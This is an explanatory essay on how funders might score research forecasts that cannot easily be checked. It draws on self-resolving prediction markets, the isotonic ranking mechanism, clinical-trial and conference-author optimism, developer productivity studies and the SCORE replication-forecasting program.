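Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that can settle without the outcome being known. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and replace the current probability with their own. After each forecast the market has a small chance of closing, and when it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the outcome. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the market towards the final forecast.

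If the last forecast is *r*, a trader who moves the market from *a* to *b* earns

*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 40% to 60%. If the last trader forecasts 70%, she receives 0.7 × 0.41 − 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.16. If the last trader forecasts 30%, she loses the same amount.

Each trader's incentive to be honest comes from the traders between her and the last one. Paying two people to agree gives them a reason to exaggerate, because under a logarithmic score two confident forecasts that roughly match score higher than two uncertain ones that match exactly. If both say 50%, the score is −0.69, but if one says 90% and the other 95%, it is about −0.22. A trader might therefore try to push her successors towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being worthwhile once the last trader has seen enough independent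 information from the people in between. The number of people needed depends mostly on how much each of them knows.

Srinivasan and colleagues' proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational and start with the same beliefs, and that each trader's information is independent of the others' given the truth. They describe tests with real people as the most important next step.

An ordinary market that is settled at its own final price lacks these protections. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble "without a fundamental value". It discusses a 2019 market on replications whose organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected real results to settle it, so its accuracy is not evidence that people would trade sensibly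 without that expectation.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Critics often object that scoring forecasters against each other rewards agreement, so an error that everyone shares goes unpunished. In August 2020, for example, the pooled median forecast for American pandemic deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who matched the other team's median would have earned the full prize no matter how wrong that median was.

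The objection is weaker against the other two methods. The truth serum pays for answers that are more common than expected, so someone who joins the majority can lose money. In a self-resolving market, a trader who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, and one who moves it the wrong way loses money if a later trader notices. But neither method penalises a mistake that nobody notices. If every specialist has the same false belief about how models represent deception, they can all answer honestly and still be wrong.

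Srinivasan and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that traders have independent information. That assumption could easily fail for deception probes. Kumar found that every existing benchmark instructs the model to deceive, so twenty traders who had all learned from those benchmarks would have much less than twenty independent pieces of information about models that deceive without being told to. The last trader would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

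Defenders can fairly reply that the alternative is often no scoring at all. In the June 2021 experiment, people scored against a panel were more accurate than people whose accuracy didn't matter, and an ordinary review panel can also share its field's errors. This is a good argument for using these methods to make a group take a question seriously, but a much weaker one for using them to score a researcher who argues that the group is wrong.

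Recent work mostly tries to bring in more evidence or to make deception harder. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes rewarding traders for submitting evidence, then using that evidence to settle questions of judgment, such as whether a policy worked. This would give traders a reason to show that the consensus is mistaken when they can, although whoever weighs the evidence might share the mistake. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict what a third will say, and reports that this resists deception. Resisting deception is a different problem from detecting a falsehood that all three models learned from similar training data.

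A funder can penalize shared errors by combining reciprocal scoring with random audits. Suppose the researcher believes 70% and expects the other group to say 30%. If the funder audits 5% of questions at the normal payment and scores the rest reciprocally, using squared distance for both, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 32%, which hides nearly all of her disagreement. If he pays twenty times as much for the audited questions, her best report rises to about 51%. Her best report is the full 70% only if he drops the reciprocal payment and relies on the audits.

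Audits can do this only where an investigator could find the truth. For question 8, on whether the project reduced risk more than similar ones, the best available investigator may be a panel that meets several years later than planned. By then its members will know how AI systems developed and which methods people used, but they will still have to guess what would have happened without her.

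## Researchers predicting the results of their own projects

Even when nobody can say what a project did for safety, people can usually check whether it got the result its leader expected and finished on time. Researchers should be good at forecasting these outcomes for their own projects because they know the details best, but they also have the most reason to be hopeful.

### What trial leaders expected

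For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the lead researchers of 4,443 newly registered trials. They asked how likely each of three outcomes was: that the treatment would do significantly better on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date first registered. They received forecasts from 740 people (a 16.7% response rate) and then waited for the outcomes.

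| | Positive main result | Full recruitment | On-time completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Investigators' AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

On the main result, the investigators did no better than someone who says 50% every time. On recruitment and timing, they did much worse than that. More than half of them gave at least a 90% chance of full recruitment, but fewer than half of the trials achieved it. The base rates for recruitment and timing also beat the investigators, but unlike the 50% guess, they had a small unfair advantage, because they came from trials registered in the same years and nobody could have known them in advance.

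Some of the confidence was unreasonable even before the results came in. About 22% of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive main result. Researchers often design a trial with 80% power, which means it has an 80% chance of detecting the effect they assume, if that effect is real. In such a trial, even an investigator who was certain the assumed effect was real should have predicted only an 80% chance of a positive result.

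Yet the AUC for the main result was about 0.76, so the leaders of successful trials had usually given higher forecasts than the leaders of unsuccessful ones. The Brier score doesn't show this because the investigators' optimism worsened it by almost exactly as much as their ability to tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones improved it. The score's difficulty term was 0.433 × 0.567, or about 0.246, and Benjamin and colleagues put the calibration error at 0.064. For the total to come to 0.25, discrimination must have improved the score by about 0.06.

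The AUC doesn't show that any one investigator could rank their own ideas, because each forecast only one trial. Some of the discrimination may come from facts anyone could read in the trial registry, such as the type of treatment. Respondents also had no reward for accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to project confidence, and nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five, which may mean that people answered quickly. A grant applicant would take more care over the numbers but would have a stronger reason to sound confident.

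### Authors who forecast and authors who rank

People who submit machine-learning papers are at least as hopeful. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had just submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, then asked them to estimate the chance that it would accept theirs. Even with that figure in front of them, respondents gave a median estimate of 70% across 9,907 answers, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

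Forecasts up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level a higher forecast didn't mean a better chance. After adjusting for other differences between groups, the average Brier score was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. It was 0.36 for people the conference had invited to review and 0.33 for those it had invited to oversee reviewers, so experience may have helped a little. Someone who forecast 25% every time would have scored about 0.19.

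The same authors did better at comparing their papers. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher in scientific contribution 66% of the time. Nobody could have got close to 100%, because acceptance is partly luck. The conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time.

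In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors who had submitted several papers to ICML, another leading conference, to rank those papers by quality, and 1,342 did. The authors also estimated the chance that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one. Their average estimate was 36.6%, and reviewers did so 42.2% of the time. The authors were slightly overconfident in their rankings, but much less so than the NeurIPS authors who had forecast acceptance.

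In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the ranked papers. Papers at the top of an author's list averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as those at the bottom. The difference was much smaller for typical papers.

| | Average citations, top-ranked | Average citations, bottom-ranked | Median, top-ranked | Median, bottom-ranked |
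|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 8 | 6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 2 |

So most of the doubling comes from a few very successful papers. That isn't a flaw for a funder who hopes to find rare successes, but the result depends on a small number of cases. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, and 5 had at least one who ranked them last. Comparing the 17 with the 5 is fairer than taking the 17 alone, because an author with two papers has to put one of them first, and a paper with several ranking authors has several chances to be ranked first. Ranked by reviewers' initial scores, 14 of the 22 were at the top of an author's submissions and 6 were at the bottom, so the authors' advantage over the reviewers on these papers is small.

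Citations are also an imperfect test of whether the authors were right. Comparing papers by the same person removes some of the advantage of working in a crowded area, and Su and colleagues got similar results when they left out self-citations. But an author who believes in one paper may give more talks about it, release better code and write a follow-up paper, which all bring citations from other people. Sixteen months is also too short to tell whether a popular idea was a good one.

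### How the isotonic mechanism uses a ranking

An author can claim a 90% chance for every paper but can put only one of them first, which makes rankings harder to inflate than forecasts. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, used this to design the isotonic mechanism, which changes reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's ranking. ("As little as possible" means minimising the sum of the squared changes.)

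Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total is 22 whatever ranking the author gives, so the ranking only affects how the points are divided among the papers.

To see why this encourages honesty, suppose an author's two papers deserve scores of 8 and 4, and the reviewers get both right. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, while a reversed one changes both to 6. If each extra point is worth more to the author than the one before, because top scores bring talks and prizes, the author is better off with 8 and 4. For example, if the value of a score is its square, the honest ranking gives the author 64 + 16 = 80 and the reversed one gives 36 + 36 = 72. Su proves that ranking honestly is the author's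 best strategy in general if the author's rewards grow in this way and add up across papers, the author knows the true order, and reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper.

The first condition fails when the author only wants as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives the example of an author with three papers worth 2, −1 and −1 at a conference that accepts anything scoring zero or more. She gets one acceptance if she ranks them honestly, but if she ranks her best paper last, the mechanism averages all three scores to zero and the conference accepts everything. A researcher who asks a funder to support three projects could use a strong one to get two weak ones funded in the same way. The problem is smaller if the funder will back only her best project. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences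 via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) finds that when only an author's best paper counts, honesty requires only that a higher score is never worse for her.

At ICML 2023, the mechanism made a single reviewer's score a better predictor of the other reviewers' scores, cutting the squared error by 19% to 23% depending on how it combined co-authors' rankings. But the authors knew their rankings wouldn't affect any decision, and only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss several ways authors might cheat, such as a professor favouring the paper of a student who is about to look for a job.

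ICML has therefore started cautiously. According to Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, the 2026 conference uses authors' rankings of their own papers to flag those where authors and reviewers strongly disagree. The people handling a flagged paper learn roughly how large the disagreement is but not its direction, and can ask for another review. Su and colleagues are also running a randomised experiment at the conference on how the length of an author's ranking affects the results, and expect to report later in 2026.

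A grant funder could ask our alignment researcher to rank her own project ideas and ask outside reviewers to judge how good the ideas are overall. He couldn't tell from her ranking whether her best idea is better than somebody else's worst. The ranking would also be useless if she has only one idea, as with the neglected direction she wants two years to pursue.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

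The trial leaders were worst at predicting when they would finish. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy. People expect a project to go according to plan even when they know similar projects have overrun. They usually take an inside view, imagining the steps and adding up the time for each. Kahneman and Tversky recommended also taking an outside view by finding out how long similar projects took and starting from that.

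In the best-known experiment, from 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. In another of their experiments, students who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic about the present one, but students who also had to explain how that experience applied to it were not too optimistic on average.

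White and Hind (2015) interviewed ten British trial leaders and managers for *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*. One investigator's example shows how the inside view can go wrong. A doctor with an interest in back pain sees up to three patients with it a week, multiplies by five for the whole practice, and expects fifteen. He remembers his own patients correctly but doesn't realise that people with back pain choose to see him and that his partners see perhaps one each.

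Some of the optimism was deliberate. One study manager told White and Hind that teams usually start with the target and the timescale and "work backward", and others described pressure to fit a trial into the money available. If researchers never believed their forecast, recalling past overruns won't change it.

A funder can apply the outside view simply by multiplying a researcher's time estimate by the ratio of actual to expected time on similar projects. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, so if a group of researchers had the same history, the funder would read "six months" as about ten. Choosing which projects count as similar is harder, because a new direction in alignment has no close precedents and a researcher can always argue that her project is unlike the ones that failed. The funder should choose the comparison group himself, before he hears that argument.

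### Developers who forecast their own speed-up

An error is much harder to correct when it goes unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a clear case of an unnoticed error in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR randomly assigned each task to one of these conditions only after the programmers had made their estimates, so they couldn't adjust the estimates to fit.

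Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that developers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24%, but took 19% longer when they could use them. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Although they had just done the work, they couldn't see how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Researchers face the same difficulty when they choose problems. A researcher who spends two years on one direction never finds out what she would have achieved in another, so experience alone may leave her confident in a wrong choice.

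The slowdown is out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but reported in February 2026 that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI (METR 2026). The measured benefit is probably too small, since the developers who refuse are the ones who think they gain most from AI. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, though METR's data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

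Even so, the new data provide some evidence that developers may be able to rank tasks by benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those where developers had predicted a large benefit. The trial leaders' and conference authors' forecasts were also more useful for ranking projects than for predicting how well each would do. The speed-up estimates come from data that METR considers unreliable, so they are only suggestive.

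The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a November 2026 METR report on the AI company Anthropic, which followed an 11-week investigation. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since people can finish their own tasks much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the staff were exaggerating, but it is a good reason to keep self-reports separate from measured results.

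Experts can also be too cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Funders who mark down every confident forecast will sometimes make the forecasts less accurate, so they need to know whether a particular group tends to predict too much or too little.

### When the forecaster can change the outcome

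Unlike a weather forecaster, a researcher predicting the results of her own project can often influence the outcome. Suppose the project has a 60% chance of success with ordinary effort and an 80% chance if she works weekends. If she forecasts 80% and works weekends to protect her record, her expected Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.24 if she forecasts 60% and makes an ordinary effort. The funder may welcome the extra work, but the score now reflects her determination as well as her judgment.

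The same incentive is harmful when the forecast is low. If she gives an experiment a 5% chance of success, she can protect her score by neglecting it. She can guarantee a good score by never running it if an unrun test counts as a "no", as in the repaired question about the deception probe. The funder should list dropped experiments separately and check her forecasts for them.

Doubt can also lead researchers to prevent the failure they predict. About 6% of the trial leaders gave their own trial at most a 10% chance of recruiting fully. If that worry leads someone to open three more clinics, the trial may recruit fully and the forecast will score poorly, even though making it was useful.

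She can also change the result by choosing when to stop collecting data or which measure to report. If her method does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding an effect. If she checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. If she collects all the data but can choose among five independent measures, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. She might do either innocently, because a researcher who expects success tends to keep looking when the first analysis finds no effect.

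A funder's attention can bias researchers' forecasts in either direction. Before the funder decides on a grant, a researcher has a reason to sound optimistic. Once she has the money, she may prefer to promise little so that any result looks like a success. If she believes her project has a 70% chance of success but reports 50%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.04. That loss is small compared with the benefit of a renewed grant, if the funder renews the grants of people who exceed expectations.

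The funder can also make forecasts come true. If he gives the best engineers and the most computing time to the projects with the highest forecasts, those projects will succeed more often, and he may conclude that the forecasters had good judgment.

### Correcting for optimism

The simplest safeguard is to have outsiders forecast the same questions on the same day, using the same research plan. They have less reason to hope for a particular result, and they can't step in to save a failing experiment. If they typically say 45% when the researcher says 80%, the funder knows about the disagreement before any results arrive. Outsiders' accuracy is a separate question, best tested by having them predict whether published findings will replicate. The researcher and the outsiders shouldn't see each other's forecasts until the work is finished, because the outsiders' doubts may affect how hard the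 researcher tries.

The funder should also have the researcher commit to an analysis plan in advance. The plan should state the main measure, the sample size, the reasons for excluding data and when she will stop. For an AI experiment, an engineer outside the team can run the final test on data the researcher has never seen. Her effort can still affect the result, but these steps prevent her from choosing the most flattering one.

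Honest optimism remains, but the funder can correct for it by replacing each forecast with the rate at which similar forecasts came true. The trial data show how much this could help.

| | Original score | Calibration error | Score after correction | Score from stating the actual rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 0.38 | 0.150 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
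| On-time completion | 0.52 | 0.406 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

After correction, the forecasts of the main result become useful. The forecasts of timing improve most, but only because the correction moves them close to the overall rate. The investigators' views about their own schedules add almost no information beyond that rate. These figures are the best case, because they use the same trials to calculate the correction and to test it.

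With one researcher, the funder has far fewer past cases and should combine her history with that of similar people. Suppose that 40 of the group's last 80 forecasts of 80% came true, a rate of 50%, while she has made ten such forecasts about her own projects and 8 came true. If he treats the group's rate as equivalent to 20 of her own cases, his estimate for her next 80% forecast is

(8 + 0.5 × 20) ÷ (10 + 20) = 60%.

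He should use a number smaller than 20 if researchers differ a lot. If the true chance is 60%, correcting her 80% forecast to 60% improves the expected Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24.

He should use the 60% for planning but score the 80% she gave. If she knows he will cut her forecasts and that only the corrected number matters, she has a reason to say 95% next time. He should also base the correction on recent forecasts, because a researcher who learns she has been too hopeful may already have lowered her numbers.

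## Predicting which published findings will replicate

Outside forecasters usually have no stake in a project and can't change how it turns out, so their records avoid two problems with researchers' forecasts of their own work. Most of the evidence on outsiders comes from replication studies, which test published claims again with new data. Researchers have forecast whether thousands of claims would replicate, but teams have tested only a small fraction of them.

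### How a replication market works

The organisers pick one claim from a paper and decide in advance what will count as a replication. The usual criterion is an effect in the same direction as the original, with a *p*-value below 0.05. (The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Traders read the paper and the plan for the new study, then buy and sell contracts that pay one token if the claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.60 therefore serves as a forecast that the claim has a 60% chance of replicating.

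*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes markets in which people trade with an automated market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from *a* to *b* gains *L* ln(*b*/*a*) if the claim replicates and loses *L* ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) if it doesn't. The organisers choose *L*, and moving the price takes more money when *L* is larger.

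Suppose the price is 0.50, *L* is 100 tokens, and a trader believes the claim has a 70% chance of replicating.

| She moves the price to | Contracts bought | Cost, which she loses if the claim fails | Profit if it replicates | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

A trader maximises her expected profit by moving the price to the probability she believes, because her profit is 100 times the improvement in the logarithmic score. The organisers subsidise the market, but if the price starts at 0.50, they can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 tokens, per claim.

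Real traders often have too little budget to keep trading until the price matches the probability they believe. For example, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave each trader 10,000 points, worth $50, to spread over a whole set of claims. After the replications, they paid traders in gift cards according to the results. Untraded points earned nothing, so traders had a reason to use them all. As in most such projects, the traders had first answered a survey asking for the probability that each claim would replicate. The average answer is a forecast that takes less work to produce and can be compared with the market price.

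### The first four projects

Gordon and colleagues pooled data from the prediction markets and surveys in four replication projects. In the table, a forecast is right if it gave at least a 50% chance to a claim that replicated, or less than 50% to one that didn't.

| Project | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 15 of 40 | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
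| Experimental economics | 11 of 18 | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 11 of 24 | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 13 of 21 | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 50 of 103 | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be luck. Market prices and survey averages also correlated almost equally with the outcomes, at 0.58 and 0.56. But the markets' average error was clearly smaller, partly because their prices were further from 50%.

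Traders were too optimistic by about 14 percentage points, almost as much as the clinical trial leaders were about their own main results. They were much more reliable when they doubted a finding. Only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed. Some of those failed replications may have missed a real effect. The psychology and economics projects used samples large enough to detect an effect of the published size 90% of the time, but published effects are often exaggerated, and smaller effects are harder to detect.

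Findings with an original *p*-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. Someone who looked only at this number, predicting success for the first group and failure for the second, would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

The markets ranked the findings better, since the *p*-value groups had a correlation of only 0.46 with the outcomes. But the averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply a Brier score of about 0.19 for the markets, and forecasting 74% or 28% according to the *p*-value would have scored about 0.20. The *p*-value rule has a small unfair advantage, because its two rates come from the same findings it is scored on. Even so, a funder who wants to pay for judgment beyond what is printed in the paper should compare forecasters with the *p*-value rule.

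### The SCORE program

The four projects covered few findings, most of them from psychology. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a much larger program called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The department uses social science in its planning and wanted to score how far it could trust each claim. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing. Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers, and three others built automated systems.

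*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion (95% confidence interval: 44% to 55%). Small samples can't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

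The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the thirteen criteria that Tyner and colleagues tried, so a prediction only about whether a finding would "hold up" could not have been settled fairly. The 164 papers aren't a random sample of the 3,900, since teams could replicate only those that were feasible and that someone had the skills and interest to take on. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of those replicated.

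The first of the two human methods, Replication Markets, ran in rounds of a few hundred claims, and each round had a week of individual surveys followed by two weeks of trading (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*). In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six trades per claim. The four earlier projects had averaged 76 trades per claim, and it took 69 to achieve 90% of the markets' eventual reduction in error. The prices in SCORE were therefore based on much less trading, although traders may have needed less because they had already thought about the claims in the surveys.

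The team expected only about 250 claims to be tested in any way, so most contracts could never pay out on a real result. The team planned to rely on random audits for the markets and to reward survey answers by comparing them with other people's.

The second method, repliCATS, used a structured group discussion procedure called IDEA, for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". Participants estimated the chance that a claim would replicate, discussed it with their group, and then estimated again. A formula combined their answers into one forecast. The published dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and compares 38 of these formulas. It also includes participants' written reasons, which a market doesn't collect.

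Those reasons appear to be informative. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues had five groups of five people judge 25 claims in this way. The groups were right 84% of the time, and participants who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. A funder who stopped asking for written reasons would lose this kind of evidence about an applicant's judgment.

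### What 37 replications can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both methods' forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Median share of claims right (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |
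| Median as a number of claims | 27 of 37 | 25 of 37 |

The ranges appear to come from different ways of combining many people's answers into a single forecast. The trial leaders' predictions of their own main results also had an AUC of 0.76, but the questions were too different for a fair comparison of insiders and outsiders.

The Center for Open Science gives higher accuracy figures in its summary, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, which it says come from each method's best-performing metric. These match the tops of the two accuracy ranges in the table, but with the teams reversed, so somebody has probably swapped the names. The swap makes little difference, because 76% is 28 of the 37 claims and 78% is 29. Quoting the best figure is a bigger problem, because if a team calculates its forecasts in dozens of ways and reports whichever did best on 37 claims, some of that success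 will be luck. The medians are therefore a better guide to how the methods would do next time.

Even the medians are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is about 57% to 85% with 27 of 37 right, and about 51% to 80% with 25 right, which barely excludes the 50% expected from guessing. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92. SCORE collected forecasts on thousands of claims, but it can't yet show whether trading or discussion produces more accurate forecasts.

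### Two smaller markets

Chandrashekar and colleagues' study is smaller still, and its results are weaker. Their traders forecast 28 replications of well-known psychology experiments, which students at the University of Hong Kong carried out, some with help from early-career researchers. Sixteen of the experiments (57%) replicated, while the average market price implied a 70% chance of replication. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for the market (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (−0.12 to 0.58). The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly.

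The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Someone who knew the overall success rate of 57% and predicted it every time would have scored 0.245, so the survey was barely better than the base rate. The market's correlation was 0.08 for the first batch of twelve experiments and 0.56 for the other sixteen, though chance could explain the difference with so few cases. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but aren't a good substitute for them.

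Another market did better at telling strong findings from weak ones. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists traded on whether findings from 41 online experiments would replicate. The research team then tried to replicate the 12 findings with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with only 4 of the bottom 12. This comparison makes the traders look better than they would have over all 41, because it leaves out most of the findings they were unsure about.

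### Automated forecasts

Human forecasts take time and money, so an accurate automated system would be very useful. There was some reason for optimism before SCORE. For instance, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on the results of four replication projects and used them to predict which findings replicate, in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019).

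*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes SCORE's three automated systems for predicting what human experts would say about a claim. One used a market of trading programs, and the others analysed features of the paper or the structure of its argument. Their scores were distributed somewhat like human judgments but didn't separate the claims that replicated from those that failed. A system can apparently learn how optimistic experts usually are without learning which claims they are right to doubt.

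In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to predict which findings would replicate in the Predicting Replicability Challenge, the competition mentioned earlier in the discussion of Brier scores. Teams could use language models or any other automated method, and received the results of earlier replications as training data. The table uses each team's best entry in each round.

| Round | Claims | Teams | Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
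|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 45 points (78% − 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 32 points (61% − 29%) |

The first round's entries were hardly better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.53. The second round's median was 0.66, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The claims in those two rounds came from SCORE, while the third round's came from a separate project on health behaviour. COS reports that the third-round systems still ranked the claims fairly well, but their calibration was worst for their most confident predictions. A funder who uses such a system in a new field should therefore trust its ranking more than its percentages until there are some results from that field to correct the percentages.

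The second round's median of 0.66 is below the 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasts, but the claims were different and the best systems scored above the median. The preprint on the first two rounds reports that the top models did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. Automated forecasts are now good enough that a funder should check whether a human forecaster can outperform them.

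Combining people and programs in one market has not clearly improved predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets on 30 SCORE claims in which 97 researchers took part in April 2023, before the results were published. In the hybrid markets, the researchers traded alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets mostly matched or beat program-only markets, based on the hybrid markets' lower average error in four of six fields.

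The paper's tables support a less favourable reading. The programs alone predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. The hybrid markets got 16 right. The hybrid markets' prices give a Brier score of about 0.246, compared with 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for someone who gave every claim the actual success rate of 57%. On the 15 claims that researchers also traded without the programs, the researchers got nine or ten right, depending on how an inconsistent entry is read, and the hybrid markets got seven.

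A crowdsourced, AI-assisted review on PREreview makes a similar criticism, that beating a system which always predicts success is weak evidence. It also notes that the comparisons between fields use five claims from each field. The programs were older and simpler than current language models, so the study provides little evidence about what a hybrid market could achieve now. Nobody can repeat the study on the same claims, because traders could look up SCORE's public results.

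### What these forecasts measure

Forecasters can often predict which published findings will replicate, but conventional expertise seems to help less than one might expect. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* describes 233 people without a psychology doctorate who judged whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a short description, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

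In Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, groups of beginners correctly classified 69% of the claims that had a good replication, and more experienced groups 61%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experience helps. Marcoci and colleagues also cite a study in which well-published cancer researchers predicted the results of repeating five mouse experiments. None of the five replicated, and the researchers' predictions of statistical significance were right only 30% of the time.

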